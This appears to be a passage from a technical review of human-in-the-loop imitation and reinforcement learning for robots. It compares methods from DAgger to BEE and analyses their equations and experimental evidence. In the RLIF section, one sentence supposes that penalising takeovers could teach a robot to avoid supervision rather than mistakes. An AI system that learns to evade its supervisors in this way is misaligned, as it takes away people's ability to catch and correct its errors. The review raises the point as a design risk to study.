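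With the same numbers and $u = 1$, this bound is 1 rather than 100. But $u$ is small only if the expert can quickly undo a mistake. If a spilled cup ruins the whole task, $u$ can be as large as 100, which brings the bound back to 100. The error rates in the two bounds are also measured on different states. A policy that errs 1% of the time on an expert's demonstrations might err 5% of the time in the messier states it reaches alone, which would raise the second bound from 1 to 5.

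### DAgger and HG-DAgger

To train a policy on its own states, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reached with the action they would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
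4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert can also control a random share of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove that one of the resulting policies achieves the second bound to within a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning roughly that the training error has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

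Labelling every state is hard for people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task with 20 commands a second would need 600 labels per attempt. Labelling while the robot moves is no easier, according to Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*. A person whose steering has no effect on the car gets no feedback from it. If control switches at random from step to step, the car seems to respond late, and the person may overcorrect. In both cases, the labels may differ from how the person would really drive.

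HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, avoids this by giving the person uninterrupted control from the moment they take over until the car is safe again. Only the steps they controlled go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars. They started with a policy trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions and collected as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy controlled more of the steps. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag in the car's controls made the expert's labels less accurate.

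They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, for roughly a kilometre each. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that this is too little driving to establish a difference.

They also used the takeovers to predict danger. At each takeover, they recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed, which ThriftyDAgger also uses as a sign of unfamiliarity. They set the danger threshold to the average disagreement over the most recent 25% of takeovers. The finished policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above this threshold as when it started from states below it.

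### What gating leaves out

A person who takes over early keeps the robot out of the worst situations, so those situations are missing from the data. If someone always catches the arm 5 cm from the edge of the desk, the policy gets no examples of what to do at 2 cm, which it may need later when nobody is there to catch the arm. DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every state the policy reaches, so it doesn't apply to HG-DAgger.

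The mixture of states also changes during training, because people intervene less often and in different places as the policy improves. They also rescue attempts that would have failed, so the recorded attempts can all end in success. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) found that a reinforcement learning method had difficulty learning useful values from data of this kind.

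HG-DAgger discards the steps that the policy controlled. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy retrained without them may behave quite differently and make new mistakes in states where the corrections don't help. Keeping the policy's own steps holds its behaviour closer to what it was, so it continues to reach the states where people have shown it what to do.

### Giving corrections more weight

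If the algorithm trains on every recorded step, a small number of corrections can have little effect on the policy. Mandlekar and colleagues' method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), therefore draws half of each training batch from the corrections and half from the other steps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded steps are corrections. Uniform sampling would give them 5% of the training weight in total. IWR gives each correction $0.5/50 = 0.01$ of the weight and each other step $0.5/950 \approx 0.00053$, so one correction counts as much as 19 other steps.

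The extra weight is meant to help with bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and to hand back control once it is through, so their corrections show where the bottleneck is and how to get through it. Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on simulated threading and coffee-making tasks, in which remote operators steered the arm by moving a smartphone. Policies trained on this data did better than those trained on the same amount of data from full demonstrations, and IWR did better than other ways of using the corrections.

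The extra weight can cause overfitting. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 steps in the example now provide about as much statistical information as 190 equally weighted ones. The true figure is probably lower, because the 50 corrections might come from only five takeovers, each a series of nearly identical camera images. The problem gets worse as corrections become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps were corrections, each would count as much as 99 of the other steps, and a single clumsy takeover could strongly affect the policy.

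The extra weight can also turn two good actions into a bad one. Suppose the data contain 19 steps in which the policy steers right of a pillar (+1) and one correction in which the person steers left (−1). Like the network in Yoneda's driving example, a simple policy would learn the average, which is 0.9 without reweighting, so it would still pass on the right. If the correction counts as much as the other 19 steps together, the average is 0, and the policy drives into the pillar. Two conflicting corrections can have the same effect. The risk is realistic, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and robots often solve a task in different ways.

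A policy that outputs a probability distribution with several peaks can represent both routes without averaging them. Liu and colleagues used such a policy. They also varied the share of the weight given to corrections on two simulated tasks, and success was highest when that share was about one half. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one makes the training data less diverse. The best share presumably depends on the task and on how good the corrections are.

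### Learning from the moments before a takeover

IWR treats all the policy's own steps alike, so it also trains the policy to repeat what it was doing just before the person took over. *Expert Intervention Learning* and Liu and colleagues' system, Sirius, are designed to avoid this.

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume that people let the robot carry on while its behaviour is good enough and take over as soon as it isn't. Their algorithm, EIL, learns a score $c(s,a)$ for each action, where lower is better, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. The training data impose three kinds of constraint:

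- $c(s,a) \le 0$ for steps that the person allowed.
- $c(s,a) > 0$ for steps shortly before a takeover.
- $c(s,a_H) < c(s,a')$ during a takeover, where $a_H$ is the person's action and $a'$ is any other action.

Training penalizes a score in proportion to how far it is on the wrong side of zero. For example, a score of −0.4 is penalized by 0.4 on a step just before a takeover and not at all on a step that the person allowed. An allowed action only has to be good enough, so the policy can replace it with a better one. The algorithm can also mark the first steps of a takeover as bad while still copying the person's actions. For example, if the cup is already hanging over the edge, pulling it back is the best action, but the arm shouldn't have been in that position.

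Unlike a critic, the score doesn't forecast future reward, so a bad score doesn't spread to the earlier actions that led to the problem. The designer has to choose how far back to assign blame. Spencer and colleagues used EIL and a few hundred samples of expert control, about a minute's worth, to teach a robot car from scratch to avoid collisions.

The algorithm depends on people being consistent about when they step in. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), which draws on EIL's way of dividing up a drive, notes that methods of this kind perform well only when interventions are consistent. Someone who takes over out of boredom, for example, would mark good driving as bad. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from both the presence and the absence of interventions, but it uses a model of how interventions occur rather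 than a fixed rule.

Sirius still trains the policy by imitation but divides the data into four classes. Corrections get half of the total weight, and the original demonstrations keep the share they have in the data. The 15 steps before each takeover get no weight, and the policy's other steps get the rest. Suppose 1,000 steps consist of 200 from demonstrations, 50 corrections, 45 from just before three takeovers, and 705 other steps by the policy. Those 705 steps together get 30% of the weight, and each correction counts as much as 10 demonstration steps or about 23 of the policy's other steps.

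Sirius gives no weight to the policy's steps just before a takeover, so the policy isn't trained to imitate them, but it isn't trained to avoid them either. This does less damage than marking the steps as bad if the person took over for no good reason, but it wastes information if they had one.

Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. But the mistake that leads to a takeover may happen much earlier. If the arm grasps a cup badly and the cup starts to slip five seconds later, Sirius leaves the slipping out of training but still trains the policy on the bad grasp.

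After three rounds of training on two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius did better than IWR, plain imitation and a reinforcement learning method on all four. The paper reports improvements of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods. Removing the special treatment of any class reduced success. People also had to intervene less as training went on, and this reduction was larger than with IWR.

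The real-robot evidence is limited because the researchers trained only one policy per method and tested each policy 32 times. In that many attempts, a policy with a true success rate of 80% could easily score from 66% to 94%. Each task also had only one operator, so it isn't clear whether two seconds would suit other operators.

The interventions also helped the researchers decide which data to delete. On one simulated task, they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded attempts, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The policy did at least as well as one trained on all the data, and training converged twice as fast. Deleting the attempts with the most interventions, the oldest attempts or random ones didn't work as well.

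### Blending during a correction

All these methods give the person full control during a takeover. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, instead blend the person's command with the policy's. The person still decides when to intervene, but during the intervention the robot executes a linear blend, with weight $\alpha$ on the policy's command and $1-\alpha$ on the person's. The system calculates a separate $\alpha$ for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation:

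$$\alpha = f(S-M)\,f(C-M), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-0.5)}}.$$

$S$ measures how closely the two commands agree in direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). $C$ is the policy's confidence, which is high when the current situation resembles its training data. $M$ is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. The system then averages the result with the previous step's weight so control doesn't change abruptly.

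This rule largely avoids the problem of two safe commands averaging to one that causes a collision. If the person pushes hard, or in the opposite direction to the policy, the target for $\alpha$ is almost zero and the person gets control within a few steps. The policy keeps most of the control only when the person pushes gently in roughly the same direction as the policy.

The policy then trains on the executed action. Suppose it commands 0.2, the person commands 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The label is 0.5, so the policy learns to go only halfway to the person's command. If the person keeps commanding 0.8, later corrections can close more of the gap, but the old label stays in the data.

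Smith and colleagues compared BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger over five rounds. Two of the researchers supplied the corrections, and training gave corrections half of the weight, as in IWR. The success rates without human help were:

| Task | Attempts per policy | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real) | 20 | 15% | 50% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real) | 20 | 40% | 70% |
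| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 100 | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 100 | 5% | 12% |
| Moving an object to a cabinet (simulated) | 100 | about 90% | about 90% |

BlenDAgger was ahead in every round on both real tasks. But two equally good policies, tried 20 times each, would show a gap as large as the one on the cupboard task about one time in nine. The demonstrators also knew which method they were using. They intervened for about as many steps with both, which is some evidence that they didn't try harder with BlenDAgger.

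For the real tasks, the researchers found that training on the policy's own steps reduced success, so they left those steps out and filled the other half of each batch with the original demonstrations. This complicates Mandlekar and colleagues' case for keeping the policy's steps. Keeping them presumably helps only if the policy already behaves reasonably well.

The researchers think blending may help because it makes corrections smoother and closer to the existing data. With BlenDAgger, actions changed 57% less at the start and end of interventions, and the movements were 14% more similar to earlier training data. But similarity isn't obviously an advantage, since corrections are meant to cover unfamiliar states. A policy might learn more easily from gentle corrections and still fail to recover from a serious mistake.

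Fourteen novices then tried both methods on the real tasks. They finished faster and spent fewer steps intervening with BlenDAgger, but the study found no reliable difference in workload, and the novices didn't perceive BlenDAgger as smoother. Policies trained on their BlenDAgger corrections did better in three of four comparisons. On the almond task, training on novices' HG-DAgger corrections reduced the rate of full success to zero. Both methods improved policies less with novices' corrections than with the researchers' corrections.

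### Does blending hide what the person wanted?

A blended label can conceal a disagreement. Suppose the policy is lowering a cup at 0.8 of full speed, and the person wants 0.2. They push gently downwards. The directions agree, so $S = 1$, and the push is gentle, so $M = 0.2$. If the policy's confidence is 0.9, $\alpha$ settles at about 0.84, and the cup descends at

$$0.16 \times 0.2 + 0.84 \times 0.8 \approx 0.70.$$

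The system has interpreted a request to slow down as agreement, and 0.70 becomes the label.

A policy trained on the person's command instead of the executed action wouldn't necessarily learn what they wanted, because people watch how the robot responds and adjust. If the policy commands a speed of 0.2 and the person wants 0.5, they may command 0.8, since blending the two commands equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 0.5. The executed action is then what they wanted, and copying their command would make the policy overshoot.

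Smith and colleagues tested both kinds of label on the coffee task:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blended control, trained on the executed action | 8% | 15% | 27% |
| Blended control, trained on the person's action | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Fixed blend ($\alpha = 0.5$), trained on the executed action | 3% | 13% | 15% |

Training on the executed action worked better than training on the person's action in every round, but by round 3 the difference was only four percentage points. Results vary by about that much between training runs, and the researchers did only one run with the person's actions as labels. Most of the advantage over HG-DAgger in round 3 therefore seems to come from how blending changes the states and commands in the data rather than from the choice of label.

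The fixed blend also did better than HG-DAgger, so the details of the arbitration may not matter much for training. But they do matter to the person, because with the fixed blend the robot typically took 1.15 seconds to come close to the commanded movement, compared with 0.20 seconds for BlenDAgger and 0.15 for HG-DAgger.

None of these comparisons measures what the demonstrators would have done alone. Researchers couldn't infer it even from a log of the person's and the machine's commands, because the person was already reacting to the blend of the two. They could find out by giving people full control in a random sample of interventions and comparing their actions with those taken under blended control in similar situations.

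## How can reinforcement learning use corrections without becoming unstable?

A policy that only copies corrections will rarely become much better than the person who supplied them. Reinforcement learning can do so because it scores actions by their results. If a person fumbles a grasp and the robot later finds a quicker one, the quicker grasp scores higher. But the scores come from a critic that is still learning from a mixture of human and robot actions. If the critic scores a bad action too highly, training moves the policy towards that action, and the robot can get worse the longer it trains.

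### How HIL-SERL learns

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, the starting point for most of the later methods. Before training, an operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The operator also records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which train a classifier to recognize success from camera images. The classifier gives a positive reward when the task is complete and 0 at every other step. Training then repeats these steps:

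1. The policy proposes an action. The robot executes it unless the person has taken over, in which case it executes the person's action.
2. The algorithm stores each step, with the executed action, in a replay buffer for online data. It also copies the steps that the person controlled into a second buffer, which holds the demonstrations.
3. It draws half of each training batch from each buffer.
4. It updates the critic and the policy on the batch, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

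The critic's update reduces the average of

$$\Big(Q(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the executed action, $a'$ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state, and $\bar Q$ is a separate copy of the critic that keeps the target steady. The policy's update increases the average of

$$Q(s,a_\pi)+\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $a_\pi$ is an action drawn from the policy, $\mathcal H$ measures how random the policy's choices are, and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness to keep for exploration. No term makes the policy copy the person. A correction changes the policy only by changing the critic.

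The algorithm has to store the executed action because the reward and the next state result from that action. If the policy proposes moving right but the user moves left and the cup arrives safely, storing "right" would credit the wrong action.

The second buffer makes corrections appear more often in training batches. Suppose the online buffer holds 10,000 steps, including 500 corrections, and the second buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and the same 500 corrections. Each correction is then five times as likely to appear in a batch as one of the policy's own steps. This extra weight only makes the critic learn more about the corrections, whereas in IWR it makes the policy copy them more strongly. The critic benefits because successful steps are rare early in training.

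Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks such as inserting a memory module and assembling a shelf. It reached 100% success on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Fitting a timing belt with two arms took six hours. Policies trained by imitation on the same amount of human data succeeded between 2% and 95% of the time, depending on the task, and were slower.

### Why the critic can mislead the policy

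The policy favours the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions each have a true value of 0.3, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.45, and the policy will shift towards the action with that estimate. The inflated estimate also enters the critic's targets for earlier steps.

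When the critic overestimates an action, the robot would normally try it, fail, and learn a lower estimate. But a supervisor often takes over first, so the algorithm records the person's action and the critic never learns what the robot's action would have done. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe robots that keep returning to bad states even after repeated corrections. They attribute this to overestimation, which they say gets worse when a robot collects data slowly but updates its networks often.

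The critic can also overvalue a mistake that led the person to intervene. Suppose the robot grips a cup badly and the person takes over and finishes the task. The critic's target for the bad grip uses the policy's next action, not the person's, so in principle the grip gets no credit for a rescue that the policy couldn't perform. But if all the data after that come from the person, the network may give the policy's action almost the same value as the person's. This probably explains why Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly providing long interventions that end in success, because these cause overestimation and can make training unstable, especially early on.

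Some methods add an imitation term to speed up learning. This helps at first, when the critic's estimates are still poor, but it can pull the policy back to a clumsy correction after the robot has found a better action.

Supervisors are also inconsistent about when they intervene. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of robot failures and had two operators watch each one five times and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. An algorithm that treats the timing as exact could therefore attribute the same failure to different actions, although operators may be more careful with a real robot than with a recording.

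### Penalizing the moment of takeover

HIL-SERL does not reward or penalise takeovers themselves. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses them as the reward signal. The robot's step just before a takeover gets a negative reward, and reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that avoids this penalty. This requires neither a task reward nor a supervisor whose corrections are nearly optimal.

The critic can trace the penalty back to the kind of earlier mistake that Sirius misses. Suppose a bad grasp makes a cup slip 50 steps later, and the person then takes over. With a penalty of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the bad grasp receives a value of about −0.61, but a discount of 0.9 would shrink that to about −0.005.

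Good actions between the grasp and the takeover also receive some blame at first. This blame fades if the policy learns to avoid the mistake, because the critic's target depends on what the current policy would do next. Bad timing is harder to fix, because if a person reacts after the robot has already started to recover, the penalty applies to the recovery. A penalty might also teach a robot to avoid supervision rather than mistakes.

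### Rewarding the correction with two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues take the opposite approach in Q-OIL and give a bonus to the correction. Since they had found that people often correct poorly, they use the bonus to draw the policy's exploration towards the person's actions without requiring it to copy them exactly. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the person can replace its actions. The algorithm stores each step in a buffer $D$ with the task reward $r$ and a bonus $r_b$, which is $b$ if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. It also stores the person's actions in a second buffer, $D_H$.
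2. It trains a task critic, $Q_T$, by reducing the average over $D$ of
$$\Big(Q_T(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\,Q_T(s',a')\big]\Big)^2.$$
3. It trains an optimistic critic, $Q_O$, by reducing the average over $D$ of
$$\Big(Q_O(s,a)-\big[r+r_b+\gamma\,Q_T(s',a')\big]\Big)^2.$$
4. It updates the policy by reducing
$$-\,\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q_O(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(s,a_H)\sim D_H}\big[\log\pi(a_H\mid s)\big].$$

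As before, $a'$ is the policy's choice in the next state. The last term is a mild pull towards imitation, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Importantly, the optimistic critic in step 3 uses the task critic's estimate of the future instead of its own.

Suppose the robot makes a mistake, the person corrects it on the next step, and nothing else happens. Let the bonus be 1, the discount 0.9 and the task reward 0. Suppose also that the policy has learned to make the same correction, so $a'$ is the person's action.

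| | Single critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|
| The person's correction | $0+1+0.9\times 0=1$ | $0+1+0.9\times 0=1$ |
| The robot's mistake before it | $0+0+0.9\times 1=0.9$ | $0+0+0.9\times 0=0$ |

The single critic assigns the mistake a value of 0.9 because it led to a correction. In Q-OIL, the task critic is trained without the bonus, so it assigns the correction a value of 0 and no value propagates back to the mistake.

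Longer takeovers make the problem worse for a single critic. If the person stays in control for five steps, the bonuses add up to about 4.1, and the mistake is worth 3.7. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.025 and a discount of 0.99 in their main experiments. Even with this small bonus, a single critic would value 50 steps of help at about 0.99, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task.

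Separating the critics blocks the bonus but doesn't correct errors in the task critic. If the task critic overestimates the policy's chances of success after a mistake, the mistake still gets too much credit. The networks can also spread the bonus to similar states and actions, as Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge.

They argue that the bonus leaves no lasting bias because corrections make up a smaller share of the buffer as people intervene less. This is only approximately true. If 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps are corrections and the person never intervenes again, corrections still make up 4% of the buffer after 50,000 steps, and the optimistic critic still overvalues those actions.

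### How well Q-OIL works

Teegavarapu and colleagues first tested Q-OIL on three simulated tasks, with a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls and gives imperfect corrections. Q-OIL learned faster and succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, RLIF, HG-DAgger, Sirius, a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, and PVP, which trains the critic to prefer human actions. Tests with people are more informative, because the simulated supervisor behaves in the way Q-OIL was designed to handle.

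Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 training runs. Q-OIL again did best and needed fewer interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. This is evidence that Q-OIL learns faster, but it doesn't show that the other methods would end up worse with more training.

To test the separate critics, the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable, while a version with a single critic did worse as the bonus increased. They also trained both versions to cross a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the program had visited, and the policy got stuck.

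The tasks on a real robot arm were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than those of the baselines, with almost 30% less human effort. They tested each policy 10 to 20 times, and one person supervised the training.

### Following people only where they agree

A fixed imitation term pulls equally hard whether the person is reliable or not. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, make the pull depend on the state. Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the actions that people chose in similar states, with mean $\beta(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. It lets the policy depart further from the mean where people's actions vary more. The policy reduces

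$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2}{1+\lambda(s)}.$$

Another network outputs the multiplier $\lambda(s)$. The multiplier rises when the squared distance between the policy's action and the human mean exceeds $6\sigma(s)+0.1$, and falls towards 0 otherwise.

Suppose the squared distance is 1. Where people agree closely, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the limit is 0.4, so the multiplier rises. At $\lambda = 3$, imitation gets three-quarters of the weight and the critic gets one-quarter. Where people vary more, with $\sigma = 0.3$, the limit is 1.9, so the multiplier falls and the weight shifts to the critic.

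This also reduces the harm from averaging. If people pass a pillar sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the large spread in their actions loosens the limit. But if every operator chooses the same bad action, such as an awkward grasp, SiLRI will hold the policy close to it.

Zhao and colleagues trained policies for eight tasks on two kinds of robot arm, with the same person supervising every method on a given task. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. They also ran 15 attempts per policy on four of the tasks, and another 15 in which they moved the object while the robot was working. The table gives success without and then with this disturbance. ConRFT combines reinforcement learning with a fixed imitation term.

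| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93%, 7% | 93%, 33% | 100%, 47% | 100%, 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53%, 27% | 27%, 20% | 47%, 27% | 67%, 47% |
| Hanging a decorative knot | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87%, 27% | 47%, 27% | 87%, 60% | 87%, 80% |

With 15 attempts, each success changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The differences for the knot, and for the bin with disturbances, are too large to be due to chance in testing, though a second training run might give different results.

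On the bin task, the researchers also tried a constant imitation weight of 0.5. The policy learned quickly but got worse as more poor corrections came in. A policy trained without imitation reached the same level as SiLRI, but about 13 minutes later. So on this task, imitation mainly saved time, and the adjustable weight prevented the later decline.

They also found that the success classifier could disrupt training. Even a classifier with 95% precision before training can make many errors once the robot reaches new states, and labelling a failure as a success rewards the wrong behaviour. They therefore let the operator correct the reward with a foot pedal and retrained the classifier while the robot learned.

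### Allowing for bad timing

GAINS deals with supervisors who intervene at inconsistent times. Like RLIF, it penalizes the step before a takeover, but it also rewards success. The penalty is 1 and the reward is 10, so the same action can lead to very different total rewards depending on when the supervisor steps in. GAINS learns the whole distribution of these totals, whereas an ordinary critic learns only their average. To counter overestimation, it discards the highest estimates when computing training targets.

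The robot then samples several actions and chooses the one with the highest average over the lower part of its distribution, which was the lowest 70% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Suppose one action leads to a total of 10 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, while another always leads to 7. The first has the higher overall average, 7.8, but its average over the lowest 70% is about 6.9, so the robot chooses the second.

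This caution doesn't separate dangerous actions from actions that merely make a supervisor nervous. The learned distribution also describes outcomes the robot has seen, so it is unreliable for actions the robot has hardly tried.

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks, with three training runs each and 100 attempts per test. On one task, pushing boxes to their goals, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time. They report improvements of 44% over RLIF, 67% over HIL-SERL and 75% over Sirius. On the two easier tasks, AWAC, a method that imitates the actions its critic rates highly, did about as well as GAINS.

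In these simulations, people decided when to intervene, but trained expert policies supplied the corrections. For the two harder tasks, where GAINS had its clearest advantage, the researchers trained those policies with GAINS itself. Their corrections may therefore have suited GAINS better than the competing methods.

On the box task, success fell when an average replaced the distribution, and it fell by 13.4% when the cautious choice of actions was removed. Undoing a change to the critic's loss function reduced success by 30.7%. That change makes the critic respond more strongly to the rare, large reward for success, so some of GAINS's advantage has little to do with inconsistent supervisors.

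In the tests on real robots, human operators decided both when to intervene and what corrections to make. GAINS reached success rates above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues measured these rates over the last 10 training episodes and counted any episode with human help as a failure. RLIF did poorly on the USB task, possibly because the operators couldn't see the plug well enough to intervene on time.

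### Learning from the action the person rejected

HIL-SERL throws away the action that the policy proposed when the person overrode it. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep it and treat the intervention as a preference: in this state, the person's action $a_H$ was better than the robot's proposal $a_R$. The critic still learns only from executed actions. The policy's update has an extra term, which reduces

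$$g(s)\,\big(\|a_\pi-a_H\|-\|a_\pi-a_R\|\big),$$

where $a_\pi$ is the current policy's action and $g(s)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot proposed a speed of 0.2 and the person chose 0.8. The expression in brackets is 0.6 at the robot's speed, 0 at 0.5 and −0.6 at 0.8. It's still −0.6 at 1.0, because going above 0.8 increases the distances from the robot's proposal and the person's choice equally. In one dimension, the person's action therefore sets a direction and a minimum change, and the critic's values determine whether the policy goes further. An imitation term would pull the policy back to 0.8 from higher speeds.

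The weight depends on whether the critic still prefers the person's action. In states where someone intervened, its training target is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[Q(s,a_H)-Q(s,a_\pi)]}}.$$

If the critic values the person's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.2, the target is 0.65. If the value of the policy's action rises to 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. Since success earns a reward of 1, the values should mostly lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The preference therefore weakens but never disappears. If the critic overrates the policy's action, the human signal also weakens just when it's most useful.

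Mo and colleagues compared six methods on the same real robot arm. The figures are success rates without human help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | Modified PVP | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 32% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 34% | 68% |

The sixth method, HACO, ignores the task reward and succeeded at most 6% of the time. The results table doesn't include the number of attempts, though the percentages are even numbers, which would fit 50 attempts per policy. OHP-RL has a clear lead on the ball task but is level with SiLRI on the sandbag task.

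In the next test on the sandbag task, the operator only moved the arm away from danger instead of guiding it towards the goal. SiLRI's success fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. This makes sense, because it is reasonable to treat a move away from danger as a preference, but imitating it doesn't guide the arm to the goal.

On the bell task, a constant weight of 0.5 reduced success from 100% to 76%. But a learned weight with a fixed target of 0.5 in intervention states achieved 100%, although each attempt took 3.0 seconds rather than 2.4. So success on this task depended less on the critic's comparison than on reducing the weight in states where nobody had intervened.

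### Adjusting a frozen model

The methods above mostly train a new policy for each task. A pretrained VLA offers a better starting point, but a few dozen corrections could damage what it already knows. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, therefore fine-tune a VLA on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task and then freeze it, so that later training can't change its weights. A small residual policy learns an adjustment to the VLA's action:

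$$a=a_{\text{VLA}}+\Delta(s,a_{\text{VLA}}).$$

Schaff and Walter's copilot adjusts a human's command in a similar way.

BEE also trains a model to predict how a person would correct each VLA action. SiLRI has one limit per state, but people may agree about one part of a movement and vary in another. BEE therefore predicts a mean correction and a standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, for each of the action's $D$ dimensions. The limit is

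$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le 0.3,$$

where $\hat a$ is the VLA's action plus the predicted correction. With two dimensions and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the policy can depart from $\hat a$ by about 0.08 in the first dimension alone or 0.23 in the second alone. When people corrected the robot's arm on a phone-charging task, their corrections varied about three times as much in some joints as in others.

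As in SiLRI, a multiplier enforces the limit gradually, so the policy can exceed it. On the charging task, the policy kept exceeding the limit in some states throughout training. A separate penalty keeps the policy near the VLA's original action.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of adapting the same frozen VLA. DSRL changes the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions, and makes no use of corrections. RLT trains a policy on the VLA's output and stores corrections in its replay buffer. All three got the same number of robot episodes: 90 per real task and 45 in simulation. Each success rate comes from three rounds of 20 attempts:

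| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

On the charger and cloth tasks, training and scoring covered only the final, precise phase. Averaged over the four tasks, people controlled the robot for 30.5% of training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger task with about three times as much data, so BEE's main advantage on that task was faster learning.

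HIL-SERL and SiLRI both scored 0% on the snack and bowl tasks, and people had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. But neither method started from the fine-tuned VLA, so the comparison mostly shows how much that starting point helps. A fairer test of SiLRI's idea is a version of BEE with a single limit per state instead of separate limits. This version matched BEE on the charger but did much worse on the snack packet.

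### What freezing protects and what it rules out

Freezing the VLA's weights preserves its ability to recognize objects, follow instructions and carry out long sequences. If the adjustment goes wrong, engineers can set it to zero and get the original behaviour back. But a robot with a frozen VLA can still get worse at a task. RLT made the charger policy worse even though its VLA was frozen, because the added policy determined what the robot did.

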